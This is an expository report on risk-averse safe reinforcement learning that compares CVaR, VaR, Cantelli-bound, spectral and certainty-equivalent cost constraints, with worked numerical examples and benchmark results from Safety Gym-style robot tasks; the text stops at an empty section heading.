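# Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating the Distribution of Costs During Training

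## The problem: costs, budgets and the bad episodes that an average hides

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number called the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which in current systems is usually a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over actions. A run from a starting state to an end point is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is its return. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, regardless of how much returns vary between episodes.

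Risk-averse reinforcement learning accounts for that variation, especially the worst outcomes. Some methods train a network to predict the whole distribution of future harm and use the worst part of the prediction to guide the agent during training. The reasons for predicting the whole distribution are easiest to see by first looking at the simpler, more common approach, which limits only the average harm.

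### Rewards, costs and a budget

A designer can discourage harm by subtracting a penalty from the reward, but the right penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post announcing a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, the best policy is to drive recklessly. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy may not keep the agent safe during training.

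They propose keeping harm out of the reward altogether. The environment returns a second number, the cost, which is zero or positive and records that something undesirable happened. The designer chooses an acceptable amount of cost, such as a collision rate, and the algorithm finds the penalty that achieves it. The designer must still specify correctly what counts as harm. Critics say the approach only moves that problem from the reward function to the cost function, and Ray and colleagues answer that developers can learn cost functions from human data just as they learn rewards. The methods below take the cost function as given.

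The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, a cost function and a budget $d$. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) If $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, an episode has return $R=\sum_t r_t$ and episode cost $C=\sum_t c_t$, and the problem is

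$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C]\le d,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. The budget applies to the whole episode. In the tasks that Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, study, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and $d$ is 25. Where an unsafe step costs 1, the agent may therefore spend 25 steps per episode, on average, doing something unsafe.

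Neural networks learn by following the gradient of a single objective, so most algorithms fold the constraint into the reward with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda\ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]-d).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the adjustable fine. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$ for the current policy. When the average cost exceeds $d$, $\lambda$ rises and cost weighs more in the next policy update. When the average is below $d$, $\lambda$ falls, but never below zero. The procedure has no guarantee when it uses neural networks. Tetteh and Fleming note that it searches for a policy that meets the constraint and can fail to find one.

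### Critics, stored experience and the usual baseline

An agent would learn slowly if it had to wait until the end of each episode to judge an action. Many algorithms therefore train a critic, a network that predicts future reward or cost from a state and action. A cost critic predicts the cost-to-go, the sum of future costs where each step counts slightly less than the one before. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per step, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its value, and a cost 500 steps ahead for less than 1%.

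So the critic's quantity is not the episode cost that the budget refers to, and somebody has to convert between them. Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaces $d$ by

$$\bar d=\frac{(1-\gamma^{T})\,d}{(1-\gamma)\,T},$$

with $\gamma$ the discount factor and $T$ the maximum episode length. For $d=25$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $T=1000$ this gives about 2.5. The formula assumes that cost accrues evenly over the episode, and Yang concedes that the assumption is not strictly correct, since real episodes often incur no cost early on.

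Algorithms also differ in which experience they learn from. An on-policy algorithm collects data with its current policy, updates the policy, and then collects new data. An off-policy algorithm stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it repeatedly, including steps taken by older or more exploratory policies. Off-policy learning needs fewer interactions with the environment, which matters when each interaction can do damage. But it also allows the policy that collects data to differ from the one being learned, so a constraint on the learned policy does not bind the policy that acts. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, give this as one reason why off-policy methods exceed their cost budgets while collecting data. Another is that their critics tend to underestimate cost. They also observe that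 most safe reinforcement learning is still on-policy.

The standard off-policy baseline is SAC-Lagrangian. It builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that pays the agent a bonus for keeping its choices somewhat random, so that it goes on exploring. SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost critic $Q_c$ to the reward critic $Q_r$ and trains the policy to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)-Q_r(s,a)+\lambda\,Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

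where the states $s$ come from the replay buffer, the actions $a$ from the current policy, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the randomness bonus. The multiplier follows the cost critic's estimate, rising when $Q_c$ exceeds the discounted budget. Ha and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2020, described a limit on cost at every time step, but according to Yang what they implemented was a limit on the average over time.

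The policy update and the multiplier update both use only the expected cost, so SAC-Lagrangian is risk-neutral. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) proposes a risk-averse algorithm that becomes SAC-Lagrangian when its caution setting is neutral.

### What the average hides

Tetteh and Fleming give an example of a policy that runs for 100 episodes. It incurs no cost in 90 of them and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. The mean cost is 10, well below a budget of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

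A Lagrangian method cannot detect these bad episodes. It computes a violation of 10 − 25 = −15, so it lowers $\lambda$ and lets the policy take more risk, just as it would for a policy that cost 10 in every episode. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a policy could even be unsafe for all 1,000 steps of one episode in forty and still meet the constraint exactly, provided the other 39 had no unsafe steps.

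Two quantities borrowed from finance describe the bad end of the distribution. Both need a tail fraction $\alpha$, the share of worst outcomes that counts. Value at risk (VaR) is the lowest cost level that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes exceeds. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. With $F_C^{-1}(u)$ for the cost level below or at which a fraction $u$ of episodes fall,

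$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=F_C^{-1}(1-\alpha),\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

For 100 episodes and $\alpha=0.1$, CVaR is the mean cost of the ten most costly episodes. Here it is 100, which exceeds the budget even though the policy's mean cost is within it. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe when its CVaR is within the budget. A tail-safe policy can still have single episodes above the budget, as long as the average cost of the worst tenth is within it.

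The verdict depends a good deal on $\alpha$. For the same hundred episodes:

| Tail fraction α | VaR | CVaR | CVaR within a budget of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 100 | no |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 | no |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50 | no |
| 0.4 | 0 | 25 | just |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | yes |

At $\alpha=1$, CVaR is the mean, which is the risk-neutral case. In the row for $\alpha=0.1$, VaR is 0 because exactly 10% of episodes exceed a cost of 0. It would still be 0 if those ten episodes had cost a million each, because VaR marks where the tail begins and doesn't measure how large the costs in the tail are.

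The same row shows that two definitions of CVaR can disagree. Yang and colleagues write CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at least VaR, which matches the integral above when the distribution is smooth. Here VaR is 0 and every episode costs at least 0, so their expression averages all hundred episodes and gives 10. This can easily happen when costs count unsafe steps, because they are whole numbers with many ties at zero. The integral, or sorting the episodes and averaging the top ten, is therefore the safer definition.

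Papers also differ in how they label CVaR. Some use the confidence level, as is common in finance, so the average of the worst 10% of outcomes is written as CVaR at 0.9. Misreading that 0.9 as the share of worst outcomes turns a strict constraint into a weak one, because the worst 90% of outcomes in the example average about 11, barely more than the mean. In this report, $\alpha$ is the share of worst outcomes, so a smaller $\alpha$ means more caution. The worst outcomes can also be the low values instead of the high ones. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024), a method for teaching a small rally car to drive fast off-road, has no separate cost and applies CVaR to returns, where lower is worse.

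### Chance and ignorance

A predicted distribution can be wide for two reasons. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation that comes from chance in the environment or in the policy's own random choices. Suppose the rally car has hit the same bump at the same speed several hundred times and rolled over in one attempt out of twenty. The critic has enough data to estimate the odds well, and more driving will not change them, but the agent can avoid this uncertainty by acting differently, for instance by slowing down. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Suppose the car has never driven above half throttle and the policy selects full throttle. Full throttle may be safe, but the critic has no data there, so its prediction is a guess. A few runs at full throttle would reduce this uncertainty, though they could be dangerous.

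A single critic cannot easily distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of separate critics, whose predictions come to agree where there is plenty of data and tend to differ where there is little. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) applies this to critics that predict the quantiles of a distribution. It measures epistemic uncertainty by the variance between critics, quantile by quantile, and aleatoric uncertainty by the variance of the averaged distribution. For example, two critics can have a mean predicted cost of 50 with either kind of uncertainty. If both predict an even chance of cost 0 or cost 100, their predictions agree, and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one predicts 0 for certain and the other 100 for certain, averaging their quantiles gives 50 with no spread, and all the uncertainty is epistemic.

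Stachowicz and Levine argue that epistemic uncertainty contributes more to catastrophic failures during training, when it is often unclear whether a failure is possible, and that aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, dominates once the policy has settled. A method that models only aleatoric uncertainty may therefore produce a careful final policy but still let the robot crash often during training.

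### Safe afterwards, or safe all along

"Safe reinforcement learning" covers two aims, a safe finished policy and safety during training, and a method can achieve one without the other. If a faithful simulator exists, only the finished policy has to be safe, because crashes in simulation hurt nobody. If the agent has to learn in the real world, the cost it incurs while collecting data also matters. Yang remarks that most research assumes a simulator is available and doesn't assure safety during training.

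An agent that starts with no knowledge can't be strictly safe from the first step. Its policy is arbitrary, its cost critic has not been trained on any costs, and in general it can discover that an action is harmful only after it or someone else has tried it. OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random at the start of training. The multiplier doesn't help early on either. In the *Safety-Gymnasium* experiments of Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), $\lambda$ starts at 0.001 for most of the Lagrangian algorithms, so costs have little effect on the policy until enough violations have raised it. They report that a higher starting value makes exploration safer but can keep the agent from completing the task. Avoiding the problem requires knowledge from outside the training run, such as a set of states already known to be safe, or a cautious policy that the agent learned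 earlier somewhere harmless.

The two aims need separate measurements. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's return, the final policy's episode cost, and the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps. Multiplying the cost rate by the average episode length shows whether the average training episode stayed within budget, but this average can hide bad episodes. If the first 100 episodes of a run cost 200 each and the next 900 cost 5 each, the average is 24.5, which is within a budget of 25 even though each of the first 100 episodes cost eight times that budget. Ray and colleagues warn that averaging over a long run can hide a bad beginning.

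### The tasks most experiments use

Nearly all the experiments in this field use two related collections of simulated robot tasks. One of them is Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019. In its tasks, a robot must reach a series of goal positions, press the highlighted button among several, or push a box to a target. The robot can be Point (which turns and moves forwards or backwards), Car (two driven wheels) or Doggo (four legs). It has to avoid hazards, which are circles on the floor that it should not enter, and in some tasks fragile vases, pillars or moving objects called gremlins. By default, each step with an unsafe interaction adds a cost of 1. The layout changes at random with every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route, and costs are harder to avoid in some layouts than in others.

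Safety-Gymnasium, from Peking University and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is the successor that most recent papers use. Its task names combine robot, task and difficulty. In PointGoal1, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation, the Point robot faces eight hazards and one vase, which it can hit without incurring a cost. PointGoal2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and hitting a vase does incur a cost. The reward grows as the robot gets closer to the goal, with a bonus on arrival, and an episode ends after 1,000 steps.

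Safety-Gymnasium also has locomotion tasks, in which simulated bodies such as Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah earn reward for moving fast and incur a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. According to its *Safe Velocity* page, the limit is half the top speed that an agent reached after a million steps of training with PPO, a widely used unconstrained on-policy algorithm.

The two families differ even in average cost. On the Ant speed task, where the budget was 25, Ji and colleagues measured a mean episode cost of 944 for plain PPO and 5 for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, but return fell by 45%. On PointGoal1, the multiplier reduced cost only from 48 to 38, still over budget, and return fell by more than half. The Ant robot can slow down at any moment to reduce its cost, but in PointGoal1 hazards lie between the robot and its goal, in a new arrangement each episode.

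Numbers from different papers are not always comparable, even for tasks with the same name. Li and colleagues set the budget at 10 for navigation and 5 for speed limits instead of 25. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes a hazard cost that grows as the robot moves deeper into the circle, whereas Tetteh and Fleming add up signals of 0 or 1. The tasks are also less varied than their number suggests. *HASARD* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, points out that the six speed tasks share one objective and could be considered a single environment with different robots, and that the navigation tasks differ only slightly from each other. A method that does well on ten of these tasks may therefore have been shown to work on only two kinds of problem.

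## Choosing which measure of risk to constrain

To compare the distribution of a policy's episode cost $C$ with the budget $d$, the designer needs a risk measure, a rule $\rho$ that turns the distribution into a single number. The constraint is then $\rho(C)\le d$. The objective is usually still the expected return. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth and Fu, 2018) reviews methods in which the risk measure appears only in the constraint.

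Finance has a standard test for risk measures. A measure is coherent if it meets four conditions:

- If one policy costs at least as much as another in every case, its risk is at least as high (monotonicity).
- Adding a fixed amount to every cost raises the risk by that amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- The risk of two costs added together is at most the sum of their separate risks (subadditivity).

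Subadditivity matters when a designer gives collisions and speeding separate budgets and wants the total to stay within the sum of the two.

### Formulas built from the mean and standard deviation

The simplest way to look beyond the average is to add a multiple of the standard deviation, $\rho(C)=\mu+k\sigma$. This needs only two estimates, the average of $C$ and the average of $C^2$. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, use

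$$k=\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $C$ is Gaussian, the result is exactly the CVaR. At $\alpha=1$ the factor is zero and only the mean remains, and at $\alpha=0.1$ it is about 1.755.

Episode costs are often far from Gaussian. The policy from the earlier example, with 90 episodes at 0 and 10 at 100, has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. The formula therefore gives a CVaR of about 63, but the true CVaR is 100. With a budget of 70, this policy would wrongly satisfy the constraint.

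The formula can also overestimate risk. A policy that costs 0 or 100 with equal probability has a mean and a standard deviation of 50, so the formula gives 138, which is more than the policy can ever cost. For a policy that always costs 100, the formula gives 100. It therefore rates the second policy as safer, even though its cost is never lower than the first policy's. This violates monotonicity, so the formula isn't a coherent risk measure.

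A larger factor removes the Gaussian assumption. Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with a finite mean and variance:

$$P(C\ge\mu+x)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+x^2}\qquad\text{for } x>0.$$

Setting $x=d-\mu$ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\alpha$ gives, after rearranging,

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\le d.$$

A policy with a mean below $d$ that meets this condition exceeds the budget in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, whatever the shape of the distribution. The left-hand side is also an upper bound on the CVaR. At $\alpha=0.1$ the factor is 3, so the bound for the 90/10 policy is $10+3\times30=100$, which equals its true CVaR. The bound is exact here because, for a given mean and standard deviation, CVaR is highest when a fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes sits at one high value and the rest at one low value. For most other distributions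 the bound is too high. For example, it is 200 for the policy that costs 0 or 100 with equal chance, whose true CVaR is 100.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) provides data on both errors. They trained policies to exceed a budget in at most 2% of episodes. By the second half of training, the budget was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost in one task and 5.0 in another. If costs were Gaussian, the chance of exceeding it would be around one in a billion in the first task and one in ten million in the second. The policies actually exceeded it in 0.2% and 1.1% of episodes, so the Gaussian estimate understated the risk by factors of two million and thirty thousand. Cantelli's inequality gives 2.6% and 3.8% for the same distances, overstating the risk by factors of about 13 and 3.5.

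### Probability of exceeding the budget, VaR and CVaR

A designer can also limit the probability of a bad episode directly, with $P(C>d)\le\alpha$, which is the same constraint as $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$. Any algorithm for average costs can handle this constraint. If the environment assigns a cost of 1 at the end of every episode that went over budget and 0 otherwise, the expected value of this new cost is the probability of exceeding the budget. But as with VaR, the size of the excess doesn't matter, so the 90/10 policy passes at $\alpha=0.1$.

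VaR isn't coherent either, because it isn't subadditive. Suppose a robot has two independent hazards, and each costs 100 in 8% of episodes and nothing otherwise. At $\alpha=0.1$, each has a VaR of 0. Together they cost something in about 15% of episodes, so the VaR of the total is 100. Checking each hazard's VaR against its own budget would therefore miss the risk of the total. The CVaR of each hazard is 80, and the CVaR of the total is about 106, which is less than the sum of 160.

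Wu, Lei and Huang (2026) note in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* that CVaR is coherent. But CVaR ignores everything below the tail and how costs are spread within the tail. A tail of ten episodes at 100 has the same average as a tail with one episode at 1,000 and nine at 0, so both give the same CVaR.

CVaR also has a second formula, which most algorithms rely on:

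$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. For the 90/10 policy at $\alpha=0.2$, a threshold $\eta$ of 0 gives 50, a threshold of 50 gives 75, and a threshold of 100 gives 100. The minimum is 50, which is the CVaR, and the threshold that achieves it is the VaR. The advantage of this form is that once $\eta$ is fixed, what remains is an ordinary expectation, so nobody has to sort episodes.

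*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh, Janson and Pavone, 2017) built on it with a method that adjusts the policy, the threshold and a Lagrange multiplier together. The paper covers both CVaR constraints and limits on the probability of exceeding a budget. Tangri and Calliess point out that the method does not guarantee safety during training.

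### Spectral measures and optimized certainty equivalents

Two families generalise CVaR. A spectral measure averages all the quantiles with weights that never decrease towards the bad end:

$$\rho_w(C)=\int_0^1 w(u)\,F_C^{-1}(u)\,du,\qquad \int_0^1 w(u)\,du=1.$$

CVaR gives weight $1/\alpha$ to the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes and none to the rest. A designer who also cares about ordinary episodes could average the mean and the CVaR, which comes to 55 for the 90/10 policy. This average is a spectral measure, and every spectral measure is coherent.

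A spectral constraint isn't linear in the distribution, so the usual convergence proofs for constrained reinforcement learning don't apply. *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) splits the problem into two levels. The outer level adjusts auxiliary variables that describe the risk measure, and the inner level finds the best policy for their current values. Kim, Cho and colleagues prove convergence to an optimum in the tabular setting, where the states and actions are few enough to list, and say that theirs is the first such guarantee. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in their continuous control experiments the method performed best among the risk-constrained algorithms that met the constraints.

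An optimized certainty equivalent, or OCE, keeps the minimum over a threshold and changes the penalty:

$$\rho_g(C)=\inf_t\big\{t+\mathbb{E}[g(C-t)]\big\}.$$

With $g(u)=(u)^+/\alpha$, the OCE is CVaR. With an exponential penalty, it becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta C}]$, which takes account of every episode but weights high-cost ones far more. For the 90/10 policy and $\beta=0.1$, its value is 77. Doubling all the costs more than doubles it, to 177, so this measure isn't coherent, and OCEs in general need not be.

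| Measure | Value for the 90/10 policy at α = 0.1 | What it ignores | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | all variation | yes |
| Mean + 1.755 standard deviations (Gaussian) | 63 | the shape of the tail | no |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations (Cantelli) | 100 | the shape of the tail | no |
| Probability of exceeding 25 | 0.1 | the size of the excess | no |
| VaR | 0 | the size of costs above it | no |
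| CVaR | 100 | costs outside the tail, spread within it | yes |
| Spectral, half mean and half CVaR | 55 | depends on the weights | yes |
| Exponential OCE, β = 0.1 | 77 | no episode entirely | no |

### How much data each constraint can use

Besides coherence, it matters how well the algorithm can estimate the measure from a limited number of episodes. Tangri and Calliess argue that the Cantelli constraint makes much better use of them. Suppose that in a batch of $N$ episodes, a fraction $p$ exceeds the budget and a fraction $f$ has any cost at all. Estimating the probability of exceeding the budget uses only the $pN$ episodes that exceed it, and estimating CVaR uses the worst $\alpha N$. The Cantelli constraint needs only the mean and standard deviation, which use all $fN$ episodes with a cost. They prove that the relative variance of each estimate, its variance divided by the square of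 the true value, is inversely proportional to these counts. With 1,000 episodes, $\alpha=0.02$ and some cost in 80% of episodes, CVaR has 20 useful episodes and Cantelli has 800.

For the 90/10 policy at $\alpha=0.1$, the advantage disappears because the ten episodes with any cost are also the ten that make up the tail. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that the gain requires $f>\alpha$.

Even when costs are frequent, the number of episodes with a cost can overstate how much data the constraint effectively uses. Suppose that of 100 episodes, 20 have no cost, 78 have a cost of 3 and two have a cost of 500. Eighty episodes have a cost, but the two largest costs account for 99.9% of the sum of squares that determines the standard deviation. The proof assumes a bound on how unequal the contributions are, and here that inequality multiplies the relative variance by about 40. The effective sample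 size is therefore about two instead of 80, the same number of episodes that CVaR would use at $\alpha=0.02$. So the Cantelli constraint uses data better than CVaR when costs are frequent and similar in size, but not when rare, very large costs dominate.

The experiments fit this. The target was again at most 2% of episodes over budget, and the comparison included CVaR-CPO, which constrains CVaR using a distributional cost critic. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot incurs a cost for the energy it uses, so costs are frequent. All 30 runs of the Cantelli method met the target there, and none of the CVaR-CPO runs did. In PointGoal, where the robot avoids hazards, both methods met it in 87% of runs. In a small grid world with icy tiles, the Cantelli method met it in 87% of runs and CVaR-CPO in 53%. The Cantelli method earned less reward than CVaR-CPO in all three environments: 81 against 123 in EcoAnt,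 4.0 against 6.4 in PointGoal, and 0.67 against 0.93 in the grid world. An unconstrained agent earned 1,321, 69 and 1.0, respectively.

CVaR is never below VaR, so a policy that keeps its CVaR within budget at $\alpha=0.02$ can exceed the budget in at most 2% of episodes. CVaR-CPO exceeded it in 3.8% of episodes in EcoAnt, so it must have violated its CVaR constraint. This supports the claim that CVaR is hard to estimate when $\alpha$ is very small.

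### Over the whole episode or at every state

Whole-episode (or static) risk applies a risk measure once, to the total cost $C$, while nested (or dynamic) risk reapplies it at every step. Wu and colleagues use the nested version for a Bitcoin trading agent. Their algorithm takes the CVaR of the immediate loss plus the estimated future loss, whereas ordinary Q-learning averages over possible next states.

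Nested CVaR can be much larger than the CVaR of the episode total. Suppose each of 100 steps independently has a one in ten chance of costing 1. At $\alpha=0.1$, nested CVaR counts the bad outcome at every step and gives 100. The CVaR of the episode total is only about 15, because 100 bad steps in a row almost never happen. A budget on episode cost applies to the total, so constraining nested CVaR would make this agent far too cautious.

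Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply an OCE to the distribution of single-step costs, pooled across all episodes with later steps given less weight. For a fixed threshold, this only changes the reward at each step, so a standard algorithm such as PPO can train the policy. They also prove that under certain conditions their Lagrangian form has the same solution as the original problem, and they say that work on whole-episode CVaR, including Chow and colleagues' work, has not shown this. Their method needs long training, however, because every update of the threshold and the multiplier requires a nearly optimal policy for the current values.

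But pooling steps hides whether the unsafe ones are concentrated in a few episodes. If a step costs 0 or 1 and a fraction $p$ of steps is unsafe, with $p$ below $\alpha$, the CVaR over steps is $p/\alpha$, so constraining it is the same as constraining the average cost more tightly. Ignoring discounting, a policy with 25 unsafe steps in every episode of 1,000 has the same CVaR as one with 1,000 unsafe steps in one episode out of forty. The method suits quantities such as speed, where the danger varies by degree from step to step.

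Lee and colleagues report a mean cost of exactly zero on four navigation tasks. The return fell from 21.9 to 13.6 in the Goal task and from 24.3 to 2.6 in the Button task, but rose from 0.9 to 2.4 in Push. These figures are averages over the last ten episodes. A policy with a 10% chance of a bad episode has a 35% chance of completing ten episodes without one, so zero cost over ten episodes is weak evidence about the tail of the cost distribution.

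Another choice is how to handle the starting state. Zhang and Weng (2021), in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, allow any risk measure with a usable gradient as a constraint, including variance, CVaR and the probability of reaching a bad state. They compute the CVaR separately for each starting state and then average, which they call the more conservative choice. It is more conservative than their alternative, taking the CVaR of an average over starting states, but it can be less conservative than taking the CVaR of all episodes together. The difference matters in Safety Gym, where the layout changes with every episode. If one layout in ten always costs 100 and the others cost nothing, averaging the CVaR over layouts gives 10, while the CVaR over the worst tenth of all episodes is 100. Kim, Lee and Oh avoid this problem by averaging $C$ and $C^2$ over starting states before they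 compute the standard deviation.

### Why a plan can stop looking best halfway through

Whole-episode CVaR matches the budget but is time-inconsistent. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that an action judged riskier than another at one moment may not be judged riskier at a later one.

For example, take a delivery robot with $\alpha=0.2$. In one episode out of ten, it has an early collision that costs 100 and ends the episode. In the other nine episodes, it reaches a junction, where it can take a detour that always costs 30 or a narrow passage that costs 50 one time in ten and nothing otherwise.

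At the start, the worst 20% of episodes are the 10% with a collision and the next-worst 10%. The CVaR is $(0.1\times100+0.1\times30)/0.2=65$ with the detour and $(0.1\times100+0.09\times50)/0.2=72.5$ with the passage, so the robot should plan to take the detour. But at the junction, the CVaR of the remaining cost is 30 for the detour and 25 for the passage. A robot that recalculates the CVaR there takes the passage. If the CVaR from the start must not exceed 70, this robot violates a constraint that its original plan would have met.

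The preference reverses because collisions already make up half of the original tail. Risk measured from the start therefore includes only the worst 11% of outcomes after the junction, while risk measured at the junction includes the worst 20%.

### Adding the accumulated cost to the state

A related problem is that an agent that observes only its current state can't account for the cost it has already incurred. Suppose its budget is 25, and one action from its current position adds a cost of 20 with probability 0.2. If the agent has incurred no cost so far, this action can't put it over budget. If it has already incurred 20, the same action raises the total to 40 with probability 0.2. A critic that receives only the position and the action predicts the same future cost in both cases, so the policy has no basis for behaving differently.

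With an average cost this doesn't matter, because past cost adds the same constant to every option. With CVaR, past cost determines whether further cost falls in the tail. The square of the total, which the Cantelli constraint needs, has the same property. If $y_t$ is the cost so far, then without discounting

$$C^2=\sum_t\big(c_t^2+2y_tc_t\big).$$

One more unit of cost adds 1 to the square when the agent has spent nothing, and 41 when it has spent 20.

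Adding the accumulated cost, or the remaining allowance, to the state solves this problem. For CVaR, the algorithm fixes the threshold $\eta$, starts each episode with an allowance $e_0=\eta$ and subtracts each cost. At the end it counts only the cost above the original allowance, which is the $(C-\eta)^+$ in the CVaR formula. The objective then involves only an expectation, and the enlarged state contains everything needed to choose an action. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024) does the same for OCEs. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) does so for spectral measures, adding the accumulated reward and the current discount factor to the state. Tangri and Calliess add the accumulated cost and the discount factor.

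Chow and colleagues proposed a different method in 2015, separately from their percentile-risk paper. It carries along the tail fraction, which changed from 20% to 11% in the delivery example. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that this method can choose the wrong action. In one example it predicts a CVaR of 100 for the return (where higher is better), but the action it picks has a CVaR of 0, and larger rewards can make the loss arbitrarily large. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) partly explains the failure with a problem in which starting fractions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a fraction of 0.5 at the same state. Each starting fraction requires a different action there, so no rule based on the state and the current fraction can satisfy all three.

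*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines the remaining allowance with a quantile critic in an off-policy algorithm called VIA. The critic takes the state, the allowance $e_t$ and the action, and predicts quantiles of the future cost. The policy update averages the quantiles that are at least $e_t$. A predicted cost of 20 therefore counts as part of the tail when the remaining allowance is 5, but not when it is 25. The starting allowance $u$ is an estimate of the VaR. After each round of 70 training episodes, the algorithm raises $u$ if more than a fraction $\alpha$ of them cost at least $u$, and lowers it if fewer do.

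In a simulated arena with eight obstacles, VIA reached the goal in 98.3% of test runs and collided in 1.7%. He and colleagues adapted CVaR-CPO to the same off-policy base and gave it the same enlarged state, but CVaR-CPO collided in 24% of runs, so the enlarged state alone doesn't explain VIA's success. They report average costs and collision rates but not the CVaR of the episode cost, the quantity they set out to constrain.

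### Acting greedily on the tail of the future cost

Many algorithms keep the ordinary state and prefer actions with a low CVaR of future cost in each state. This can fail to minimise either whole-episode or nested CVaR. Suppose the delivery robot can also choose, at the start, a long way round that always costs 70. Such an algorithm can choose the long way, although the original route is better by both measures. Whole-episode CVaR is lowest, at 65, if the robot takes the original route and then the detour. Nested CVaR is lowest if it takes the original route and then the passage, which gives 25 at the junction and $(0.1\times100+0.1\times25)/0.2=62.5$ at the start.

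At the start, the greedy robot chooses the long way round. If it reached the junction, it would take the passage, because 25 is less than 30. Its critic predicts the full distribution of costs that follows from that choice, which gives the original route a CVaR of 72.5, compared with 70 for the long way round.

In practice, these algorithms use the per-state CVaR only to steer the policy, and the multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the constraint. If the algorithm updates $\lambda$ using the total cost of real episodes, $\lambda$ keeps rising until those totals are acceptable. An imperfect per-state signal may then reduce the agent's reward, but $\lambda$ still constrains the total cost of the episode. He et al. give another reason to rely on real episodes: the critic of an off-policy algorithm learns partly from the actions of older policies, so its estimate is a poor measure of whether the current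 policy meets the constraint.

The reply works only if $\lambda$ responds to the CVaR, but in VIA $\lambda$ rises when the average episode cost plus $u$ exceeds the budget, which is a different test. For example, a policy might cost 100 in nine episodes out of 100 and nothing in the others. At $\alpha=0.1$ its CVaR is 90, but $u$ drifts towards 0 and the average cost is 9, so $\lambda$ falls if the budget is 25. Updating $\lambda$ from the average cost of the costliest tenth of recent episodes would avoid this error.

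### Setting the tail fraction and the budget

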